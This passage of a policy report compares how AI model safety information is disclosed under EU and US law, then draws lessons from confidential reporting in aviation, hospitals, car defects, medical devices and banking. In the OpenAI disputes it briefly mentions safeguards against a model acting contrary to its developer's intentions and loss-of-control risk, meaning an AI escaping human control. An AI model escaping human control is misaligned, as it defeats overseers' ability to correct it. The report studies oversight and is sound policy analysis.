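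### One model, three audiences in the EU

The EU has partly avoided this problem by not giving everyone the same document. Article 53 of the AI Act divides the information about a general-purpose AI model between three audiences:

- The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request detailed technical documentation, including how the developer trained the model and how much energy this took.
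- Companies that build products on the model receive documentation of its capabilities and limitations, so that they can use it properly and meet their own legal duties.
- The public gets a summary of the training data.

An app developer can use a list of the model's limitations, while the AI Office can compare technical details across companies and demand an explanation. Model developers can also give officials information they would not want competitors to read. The Commission issued a standard template for the public summary in July 2025, which makes developers easier to compare than under AB 2013, where each one chooses its own format. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model developers for breaking these rules.

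Journalists and independent researchers are the people most likely to notice that a developer's test was too easy, but they have no right to see the first two documents and must rely on what the developer chooses to publish. The novelist also can't find an answer about her book in the template.

### Published safety frameworks in the United States

American states have put more weight on publication. California's SB 53 followed an expert report that, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), favoured "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability". Since January 2026, the law has required the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that lists the model's intended uses, summarises their risk assessments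 and describes the role of outside evaluators. They can remove trade secrets and security details but must explain what kind of information they removed and why. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar publications. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a third from Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to verify their claims.

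Companies therefore largely write the rules they have to follow. Two disputes between OpenAI and the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, show how this works.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at this rating to keep the model from acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

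The second dispute is about a more specific promise. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control, meaning an AI system escaping human control. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no such tiers.

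OpenAI says it is confident that it complied with SB 53. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and gave Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't cover loss of control. The missing tiers suggest that OpenAI failed to publish something it had said it would, though this doesn't show that Astra is unsafe, and OpenAI may have done tests that it did not publish.

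### Vague claims and checkable ones

These disputes support both sides of the argument over whether safety information should be public. Critics of publication say it makes companies write vaguely. SB 53 adds a reason to do so, because a developer can be penalised for breaking a specific promise. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control "where appropriate", the Midas Project could not have pointed to missing tiers. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed this. A company might well write more frankly to an official who agreed to keep its report confidential.

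Outsiders can contradict only what they can see. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by comparing two sets of documents on OpenAI's websites, without inside information or legal powers. If both sets had been confidential, the omission would have gone unnoticed unless an official had made the same comparison. Even the ambiguous wording in the Codex case was useful, because outsiders learned from it that the safeguard depended on a condition they had not known about.

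How much outsiders can check depends on the type of claim. Anyone can see whether a system card contains the assessment that the company promised. Researchers can repeat a safety test if the company releases its questions and code, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for this. Usually, only someone with access to the company's records, such as a government inspector or an evaluator who works inside the company, can check what data it used or what happened during its internal tests.

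The case for publishing is therefore strongest for commitments and for tests that others can repeat. It is much weaker for training data, where developers' statements under AB 2013 have been vague and nearly impossible to verify.

California could also discourage vagueness by requiring every large developer to state, for each new model, whether it tested for loss of control, what test it used and what result would have stopped the release. A developer could still give poor answers, but it could no longer avoid these questions by leaving them out of its framework. If the full test results were too sensitive to publish, the developer could send them to the state, and officials could check the public answers against them.

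## How confidential reporting brings problems to light

Some faults are too rare for any single user to recognise a pattern. Others remain unknown because the people who made the mistake have good reason to keep quiet. Confidential reporting systems address both problems by collecting reports from many people and protecting those who send them.

### Seeing a pattern

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice about a certain drug in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A user who has 1,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the error, and would probably assume it was a one-off. A provider that handles 100 million conversations should expect 1,000 cases. Even if users report only 5 percent of them, the provider will receive about 50 reports, enough for someone to notice that they all concern the same drug.

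A small provider is much less likely to notice. With 1 million conversations, it should expect ten cases, and at the same reporting rate it has about a 60 percent chance of receiving no reports. But if 20 providers of this size build on the same model and pass their reports to one overseer, the overseer should receive about ten reports.

A plane crash in 1974 showed American airlines the danger of not sharing safety information. On 1 December, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction six weeks earlier, started to descend and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines.

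The earlier flight was a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. Investigators can learn a lot from near misses because the people involved are still alive to explain what happened. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at Denmark's aviation regulator, quotes an American safety official who complained in 1966 that the industry had "a live crew and an intact aircraft to tell the story" but never made use of them.

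Near misses are also far more common than accidents. GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, cites an estimate that for each major fatal accident there may be several hundred unreported incidents that could have revealed an underlying problem in time.

### Why a count of reports is not a measure of risk

The number of reports an overseer receives depends on how many people use a product, how often it harms them and how many of those harms anyone reports:

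reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

In the chatbot example, that is 100 million × 1/100,000 × 5 percent = 50 reports. If the number doubles the next year, the increase could have several explanations.

| What changed | Conversations | Harm rate | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 50 |
| More people used the chatbot | 200 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 100 |
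| The chatbot became more dangerous | 100 million | 1 in 50,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Users became readier to report | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 |

An official who knows the number of conversations can tell whether use has grown. The official also needs a check that doesn't depend on reports, such as a review of randomly chosen conversations, to tell whether the chatbot has become more dangerous or its users more willing to report. The sample would have to be very large, because a million conversations would contain only about ten cases of a harm this rare.

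A bare count of reports can mislead, as American near-collision figures did in the 1980s. In 1981, the US government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces flying rules, then often cited a fall in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report for Congress, recounts how a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached the national database.

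The FAA later raised its count of reports for 1984 from 299 to 589. Pilots made 758 reports in 1985, up 154 percent from the original 1984 count but only 29 percent from the corrected one.

Even accurate counts of near-collision reports were a poor guide to danger. The FAA accepted any report from a pilot who believed a near collision had occurred, however far apart the aircraft were. Reports also tended to rise with air traffic. In 1985, while reports were rising, there were 24 mid-air collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years, and none involved an airliner.

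These problems matter less to someone looking for particular faults. If ten pilots report that two beacons have confusingly similar names, that is a good reason to rename one, whether those ten are the only pilots who were confused or a tiny fraction of those who were.

### Why people keep quiet

A pilot who reports that she descended too early may be giving the regulator its only evidence against her. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) acknowledges that many near collisions went unreported before 1968 because the people involved feared punishment.

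From January 1968, the FAA promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near collision for breaking its rules. It also promised to keep the report from the public if the reporter asked in writing. The FAA ended the immunity on 31 December 1971, but its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) promised that any action on future reports would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature".

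The two circulars don't give the number of reports before, during or after the period of immunity, so they can't show how much difference the immunity made. The FAA concluded from the programme that people's willingness to report depended heavily on whether it could protect their identity.

The programme also left many pilots and controllers distrustful. They believed the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they supplied, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a history of the system that followed. When the FAA set up a broader reporting programme in April 1975, after the TWA crash, most aviation organisations opposed it.

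### How the American system works

The FAA's solution was to have NASA, the US space agency, receive the reports. In 1976 the two agencies agreed to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA had experts on human error in flying but no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence, so it could act as an "honest broker" between the FAA and the people it regulated. The FAA still pays for the system, and NASA runs it.

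Reporting is voluntary and open to anyone working in aviation, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff. They can describe their own mistakes or something they saw.

According to Eisenbraun, in the system's early years NASA first checked whether a report concerned a crime or an accident. If so, NASA forwarded it with the reporter's name to the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and sent the FAA a copy. NASA still passes on such reports with names attached and tells people not to submit them to the system, which is for events that would otherwise go uninvestigated.

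NASA staff also looked for urgent dangers, but they did not check whether the reporter had broken FAA rules. If anything was unclear, an analyst tried to phone the reporter, which would have been impossible if the reports had been anonymous. About 16 percent of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70 percent of those reporters. Staff then returned the part of the form with the reporter's name and removed any other identifying details from the text, aiming to finish within 72 hours of receiving the report.

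This protection makes the data less useful. Aviation organisations agreed to support the system only after the FAA removed the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the database. An analyst could learn that pilots were misreading a certain kind of instrument, but not that most of them worked for the same airline. According to NASA slides (2021), the system still removes company names.

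The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if the mistake was inadvertent, the FAA has not found them guilty of another violation in the previous five years, and they can prove that they filed the report within ten days.

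Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above her assigned altitude and a controller sees it on radar. The FAA can use the radar data to record the violation. If she files a report the next day and has a clean record, she keeps her licence and pays no fine. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations.

When reports revealed a danger that someone could fix, NASA sent an alert bulletin to whoever was responsible. Alerts led one major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery in the rain, and others led to corrected charts and clearer taxiway markings. In the system's first quarter, NASA received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts. Charles Billings, who managed the system, recorded 108 responses. In 70 of these cases, the FAA or another recipient was taking action.

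### How much protection is enough

The original protection was broader. One report filed in time protected everyone involved in the incident, even if the FAA had independent evidence of what they had done. In March 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond announced that he would end this "blanket immunity". He would keep reporters' names secret, but filing a report would no longer save anyone from a penalty.

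Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had been unable to take another 116 because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also doubted that much would be lost if people stopped reporting. The FAA's regional directors all thought the system had given them no significant new information.

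Pilots' and controllers' organisations replied that people would stop reporting and that the abuses were few. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA in time whether a report existed. Another 40 percent involved faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures, which punishing the pilot would not have fixed.

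GAIN Working Group E sets out both sides of the underlying disagreement about whether punishment makes people more careful. The threat of a penalty gives people a reason to think about risks before they act. But someone who doesn't realise they are making a mistake can't be deterred from making it, and a penalty gives them a reason to hide it afterwards. The group recommends asking whether another person with similar training and experience would have acted differently in the same situation. If they probably wouldn't have, blaming the individual won't help. The group would still punish sabotage and recklessness.

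Congress and the aviation organisations forced a compromise later in 1979. Since then, a report has protected only the person who files it, and the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty.

People kept reporting, despite fears that they would stop. NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year in 1979 and 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Narrower protection didn't necessarily encourage candour, because air traffic had grown, and after the compromise everyone involved in an incident needed to file their own report to be protected, so one event could produce several. But the figures do show that a system can attract a lot of reports without giving everyone blanket immunity.

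### What happened in Denmark

Denmark offers better evidence on confidentiality, because its rules changed in both directions within a few years. In 1997, its freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of its incident reports. Christensen reports that by 1998, the regulator was receiving half as many reports as in 1996. Danish accident investigators also stopped giving it supplementary information.

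Denmark's parliament unanimously passed a law on flight safety reporting in 2001, which SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report a long list of incidents, and anyone who doesn't can be fined. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from punishment unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or drug or alcohol abuse. It is an offence for officials to reveal a reporter's identity.

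Controllers and pilots often see each other's mistakes, which gives both a strong reason to report their own. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller is protected only if they have reported it too.

Danish air traffic controllers made 15 reports in the year before the new confidential reporting system and 980 in its first year. The increase shows that controllers had become much more willing to report, since the danger in Danish airspace had not risen 65-fold. It doesn't show that flying had become safer.

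Most of the new reports were also about less serious events. The 15 earlier reports all concerned aircraft that had come too close to each other. Reports of that kind roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50, which is a better measure of how far controllers had been hiding serious incidents than the jump from 15 to 980. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference.

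The law made reporting compulsory, confidential and safe from punishment all at once, so we can't tell from the rise in reporting which change mattered most. The air traffic service also explained the system to its controllers in person, promised them feedback and let them report electronically. The fall after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, because the main change then was publicity.

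The threat of punishment also seems to discourage reporting. In 1998, an airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but imposed no penalty. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon reports that Dutch controllers then filed half as many incident reports.

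Denmark also shows that the body receiving reports doesn't have to be separate from the regulator. Danish reports go to the regulator itself, but the law stops it from using them to prosecute reporters. In the United States, the aviation community didn't trust the FAA's promises, so it made sense to put NASA in between. A regulator with a better reputation, or one covered by a law that punishes leaks, may not need an intermediary.

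The obvious drawback of confidentiality is that the public can't see the reports. Congress considered this in 1996, when it was deciding whether to protect safety data that companies submit voluntarily. In a passage quoted by the FAA (2022), it reasoned that the public would lose nothing, because companies weren't publishing the data anyway and would be reluctant to share them with the FAA if the agency might release them.

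That argument works only for information that would otherwise stay secret. It doesn't justify hiding accidents, which both countries exclude from protection, or facts that companies already have to publish. The Danish regulator publishes an annual report of figures and findings from many cases, without identifying individual ones. Since 2004 the annual report has included the regulator's analysis and what it did in response, so outsiders can see whether officials are using the confidential reports.

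### How much goes unreported

Legal protection doesn't ensure that people report most of what goes wrong, and no one can tell from the reports alone how much is missing. To find out, someone has to look for harm independently and check how much of it was reported.

A 2012 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, examined harm to patients on Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people. It estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had recorded only 14 percent of the cases in which these patients came to harm.

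The follow-up examined 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, some of whom were harmed more than once or in more than one way. Inspectors identified 299 harm events and asked the hospitals about them. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals replied about 266 of the events and had missed 49 percent of those.

The 2012 finding that hospitals recorded 14 percent of harm and the later finding that they recorded about half measure different things. The 2012 figure covered only incident reporting systems, while HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* also counted harm that hospitals found through other forms of surveillance. Hospitals may have improved, but comparing the two figures doesn't establish that.

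Hospitals often took no further action even on the harm they recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported only five of the 15 recorded events that state or federal rules required them to report. The sample is small, but it shows that organisations can fail to report harm they already know about, even when the law requires it. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded and made improvements after even fewer.

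Doctors report even fewer of the side effects caused by drugs. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* and found that a median of 94 percent of side effects went unreported. A doctor may not suspect the drug, may think the side effect is already well known, or may be too busy to fill in a form.

A system that receives reports of only 6 percent of cases can still discover a distinctive harm. If a new drug causes a rare form of liver failure in 1,000 patients, 60 reports of it would stand out. If it causes 1,000 extra heart attacks among older people, 60 reports might seem unrelated to the drug, because many people that age have heart attacks anyway. To find that kind of harm, researchers need to compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not.

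The same limitation would apply to a chatbot. If it gave a bizarre and dangerous instruction, users might report it, and an overseer could spot the problem from a handful of reports. But if the chatbot made lonely people slightly lonelier, few of them would connect this with the chatbot, and an overseer couldn't tell from any number of reports whether they would have felt better without it.

### Whether reporting prevents accidents

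Reporting has led people to fix particular dangers, but there is much less evidence that it reduces accidents overall. Airline travel has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision warning systems have also improved. Moore notes that the FAA found no statistical correlation between near-collision reports and actual collisions. The reports may still have been useful, because removing a reported danger may prevent the collisions that would have produced a correlation.

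An official evaluation in 1979 concluded that the NASA system had "impressively well met" its main objective, which was to increase the flow of information. That doesn't show that fewer people died. A pilot's report may lead an airport to resurface a slippery runway, which makes it safer, but nobody can count the crashes that would otherwise have happened there.

Denmark has some evidence that is closer to an outcome. Reports revealed that aircraft and vehicles were often entering runways without permission, so the regulator launched a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Its analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flights at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen gives the number of these incursions by private aircraft:

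| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The campaign may well have caused the rise in 2003 by encouraging pilots to report incursions they would previously have ignored. The later fall is consistent with safer flying, and Denmark's regulator still averaged about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year, so people had not stopped reporting altogether. But private pilots may have lost interest in reporting incursions once the campaign was over, or may have flown less. The number of private flights at the airport each year would show whether they flew less, and a review of a random sample of control-tower recordings could test whether more incursions were going unreported.

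## When regulators do not use what they are told

A confidential report helps nobody until an official acts on it. Someone at the agency has to pick it out from trivial reports, compare it with similar ones, investigate the cause, make the company fix the fault, and warn the people still exposed to it.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, for instance when the driver's knee hit the key ring. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The recall grew to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* puts the death toll at 124 or more.

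The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, had received reports about these cars since 2003. By the time of the recall, it had about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports from GM, plus 9,266 complaints from the public, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015). These figures cover every kind of problem with the recalled models, so officials still had to pick out the reports about the switch. But some reports described the fault explicitly. In June 2005, the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt wrote to NHTSA that her car had shut off three times while she was driving, and that a service manager had reproduced the fault with his knee.

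One employee sorted all complaints first. In 2014 about 330 arrived each working day, and he spent half his time on other duties. In an eight-hour day, that left about 44 seconds per complaint. He usually passed about 10 percent to eight more specialised screeners, but between 2013 and the recall he passed on 27 of the 926 complaints about the recalled cars, or 3 percent.

The software regulators used to sort GM's field reports couldn't read .docx files, which GM started using in 2012. Before the recall, staff read only one of 13 later reports on the Cobalt's air bags that may have involved the ignition switch. They noticed only after the recall that the software had skipped the other 12.

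The reports were also hard to compare. Manufacturers had 24 codes for classifying faults in vehicles with about 15,000 parts. GM filed one report of a driver's knee turning off the engine under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another under "Electrical", and a bulletin about the same fault under "Steering". NHTSA's own contractors filed a similar complaint under headlights.

While investigating a fatal Cobalt crash, a Wisconsin state trooper searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about the car's ignition turning off on the road. In a February 2007 report, the trooper concluded that the switch had probably turned off and stopped the air bags from deploying. GM sent NHTSA the report that June. Two agency employees reviewed the file, but neither noted the trooper's conclusion.

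In November 2007, an NHTSA panel considered a proposal to investigate air bags that had failed to deploy in Cobalts and Saturn Ions. The proposal cited 29 crashes and four deaths, but the panel turned it down without recording a reason. Staff later told auditors that the panel had blamed unworn seat belts and the cars having left the road. NHTSA's head of enforcement thought the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on", so the agency assigned someone to watch for new cases. That employee left in 2008, and nobody took over the task.

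The panel did have one good argument. An investigator had found that air-bag complaints were about as common for these cars as for similar models. But complaints turned out to be a poor guide. In 2011, when NHTSA compared 22 models with possible air-bag problems, the Cobalt ranked fifteenth for complaints but fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries.

Even a well-supported proposal might not lead to a fix. In 2014, an NHTSA screener proposed investigating cars that suddenly lost their power steering, a fault that had drawn over 1,000 complaints by that November. The director decided the hazard was minimal. The manufacturer had extended its warranty to cover the fault, but the agency didn't check whether this solved the problem.

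NHTSA replied that it had received over 1.6 million records in a decade, and that its 28 screeners, analysts and investigators had carried out 1,060 investigations, which led to 1,889 recalls. The auditors also did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything, and they had the advantage of knowing which defect to look for. But the trooper did not have that advantage, and more staff alone would not have been enough, because three of the screeners who handled air-bag cases had no training in air bags.

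### Device failures that surgeons could not look up

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected reports of many medical device failures without telling the doctors who used the devices. Manufacturers normally report malfunctions and injuries individually, and the FDA puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE. From 1997, it exempted some manufacturers from this requirement for well-known problems and let them send periodic summaries, which it did not put in MAUDE. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions before it ended the programme in June 2019, according to Shuren's *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*.

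The programme, called alternative summary reporting, was meant to help overloaded staff. Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* reports that about 15 employees were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, the official who proposed the change, called the work "mind-numbing". A spreadsheet let reviewers quickly spot a new problem or a sudden increase in an old one. These were good reasons to summarise the reports, but not to hide the summaries.

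Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for similar cases and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into a hidden FDA database. The FDA later acknowledged 56,000 hidden reports from 2011 to 2018, more than half the total, according to Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.

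Manufacturers still had to report deaths publicly, so a surgeon could find out that staplers sometimes killed patients but not how often they failed. Covidien, one of the two main manufacturers, had an exemption, and its rival Ethicon did not. Most of Covidien's failures were therefore missing from MAUDE, and a hospital that used it to compare brands could have concluded that Covidien's staplers were more reliable.

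The FDA said in its defence that it already knew about these problems and wanted to concentrate on new ones. But surgeons didn't know what the FDA knew, and even Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, had never heard of the programme. The FDA itself also made little use of the information. It kept staplers in its lowest risk class, alongside tongue depressors, until after the reports became news. Its advisers recommended a stricter class in 2019, and the FDA made the change in 2021.

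### How fines can produce useless reports

A regulator can also overload itself by punishing companies that fail to report. American banks and other financial businesses, including casinos, must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. They filed 4.8 million such reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A bank has good reason to report when in doubt, because it can be fined for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be money laundering but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

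The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a bank checks each transfer and forms a view of how suspicious it is, but officials see only whether the bank reported it. The bank files a report when doing so costs less than the fine it can expect for staying silent:

cost of a report < fine × chance that the transfer is laundering × chance that officials find out

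Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 10 are laundering. Its checks flag 9 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 innocent ones. A flagged transfer has an 8.3 percent chance of being laundering (9 in 108), and an unflagged one has a 0.11 percent chance (1 in 892). Each report costs the bank $100, and officials discover one in ten of the laundering cases it doesn't report.

With a fine of $100,000, failing to report a transfer costs the bank an average of $833 if the transfer was flagged and $11 if it wasn't, so the bank reports only the flagged transfers. If the fine rises to $1 million, failing to report an unflagged transfer costs an average of $112, so the bank reports everything.

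Officials have time to investigate 50 transfers. They pick them at random from the bank's reports or, if there are none, from all 1,000 transfers.

| Fine | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | n/a | 0.5 |
| $100,000 | 108 | 8.3% | 4.2 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5 |

With the largest fine, officials receive 1,000 reports and catch no more launderers than if they had received none.

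Cheaper reporting can have the same effect. If software cut the cost of a report to $10, the bank would report everything even with the $100,000 fine, because $11 is more than $10. An AI developer that had a model write its incident reports could easily end up reporting everything too.

Takáts suggests lowering fines, charging banks a fee for each report, or promising banks with good reporting records that they won't be fined for a certain period. A fee would be a bad idea where the main problem is under-reporting, as in hospitals.

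The evidence for the model is mixed. In the United States, fines and reports both rose in the early 2000s, but prosecutions for money laundering fell after 1999, as the model predicts. Other things could have caused the fall, and Takáts describes the evidence as scattered. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and not only low-quality ones. The two findings are compatible, because in the model pressure helps until it becomes excessive, and Italian banks may have been reporting too little.

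American regulators now want to ease the pressure on banks. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposed rules that would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reports disagreement over whether this would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

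### When secrecy suits both sides

An agency may also ignore reports because it has come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. The auditors did not accuse NHTSA of this, and overload and poor training explain most of what went wrong. But one NHTSA official worried that opening too many investigations that didn't end in a recall would damage the agency's credibility with manufacturers. Officials who worry about this will tend to avoid difficult cases, even if nobody pressures them.

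The FDA's exemptions come closer to capture because both sides benefited. The agency had fewer reports to review, and the manufacturers' products looked safer. In 2013, researchers at Johns Hopkins pointed out that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robots was reporting very few injuries. Within months, Kaiser Health News found, the FDA let the company file a single public report covering about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits. The report referred to a spreadsheet of details sent to the FDA, but a count of reports in MAUDE would have included only one for all those injuries.

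This doesn't prove that officials meant to protect the company, since they may just have wanted less paperwork. Outsiders can't easily tell capture from overload or sound judgement when they can't see the reports or the reasons for a decision. In 2013, NHTSA declined to investigate 32 of 56 proposals about cars and other light vehicles, and recorded no justification for 18 of those 32. The Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* notes that the public can't see this stage of the process. An agency that ignored a warning has its own reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would embarrass officials as well as the company.

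### Making an overseer act

A deadline for responding to reports did not ensure prompt decisions at NHTSA. Managers were supposed to decide within two weeks whether to pursue a proposed investigation, but they treated this as optional, and a proposal about failing steering waited more than a year. A deadline might work better if missing it had a consequence, such as automatically sending the case to the inspector general, though NHTSA's experience doesn't show whether that would be enough.

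Agencies can also publish figures on how they use reports. FinCEN discloses that 11.7 percent of the criminal investigations opened by the US tax authority in 2025 began with a report from a bank or other business, and that officials searched its database 63.9 million times. These figures are good evidence that the reports are sometimes useful, but they don't show how many of the 4.8 million suspicious-transaction reports anyone read, how many led to action or how long that took. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting system, accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by withholding data needed to evaluate it.

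Auditors can obtain such figures without making individual reports public. Banks and other financial businesses must also report every cash transaction over $10,000, suspicious or not, and they filed about 167 million of these reports between 2014 and 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's system. The threshold has not changed since 1972, and raising it with inflation would have eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports. FinCEN agreed to take steps to reduce the number of unused reports.

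Audits are better at exposing problems than at getting them fixed. The inspector general had already audited NHTSA's defect investigations in 2011 and made ten recommendations. NHTSA acted on nine by May 2013 but took until April 2015 to finish the tenth, which was to determine how many staff it needed. It accepted all 17 recommendations in the ignition-switch audit. In October 2016, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee was asking about the status of each one, according to a letter from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016).

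The best evidence supports letting outsiders see the data. The Wisconsin trooper connected the ignition switch to the air bags partly because complaints to NHTSA were public. Kaiser Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research* describes how people quickly used the 5.7 million hidden device reports that the FDA released in June 2019. A consulting firm found that 44 percent of the devices in the hidden database were implants, compared with 10 percent in MAUDE. ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals, ranked misuse of surgical staplers as the year's top technology hazard and told surgeons to have a backup plan.

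The released files still left out what happened to the patients. A report might list a "biocompatibility" problem with a breast implant without including whether the woman had needed a replacement or developed cancer. If an agency can't publish such details without identifying people, it could let approved researchers study them under a duty of confidentiality and publish their findings.

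## The same information sent to the public, to a regulator or to both

Surgeons would have been better off if the FDA had published its stapler reports from the start, but publishing what a regulator knows doesn't always help. The ideal test would send the same facts to different audiences at random and see who behaves differently. Governments rarely do this, but a group of employers in Wisconsin let researchers try something similar with hospital ratings.

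### Hospital ratings in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison that buys health care together, published *QualityCounts*, a report on 24 hospitals. It rated them in five areas, including heart and maternity care. A hospital's rating depended on whether its patients had suffered more deaths and complications than expected, given how ill they were. The report listed the best hospitals first. It came with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

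In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) compared these 24 hospitals with the state's 98 other general hospitals, which they randomly split into two groups. Each hospital in one group received a confidential report on its own results, and the other group received nothing. The researchers dropped seven hospitals with inadequate data and surveyed the rest about nine months after publication. In *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), the same researchers checked whether patients' results had improved after two years.

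| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement projects in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement projects in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity care that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in maternity care that still had a poor rating two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

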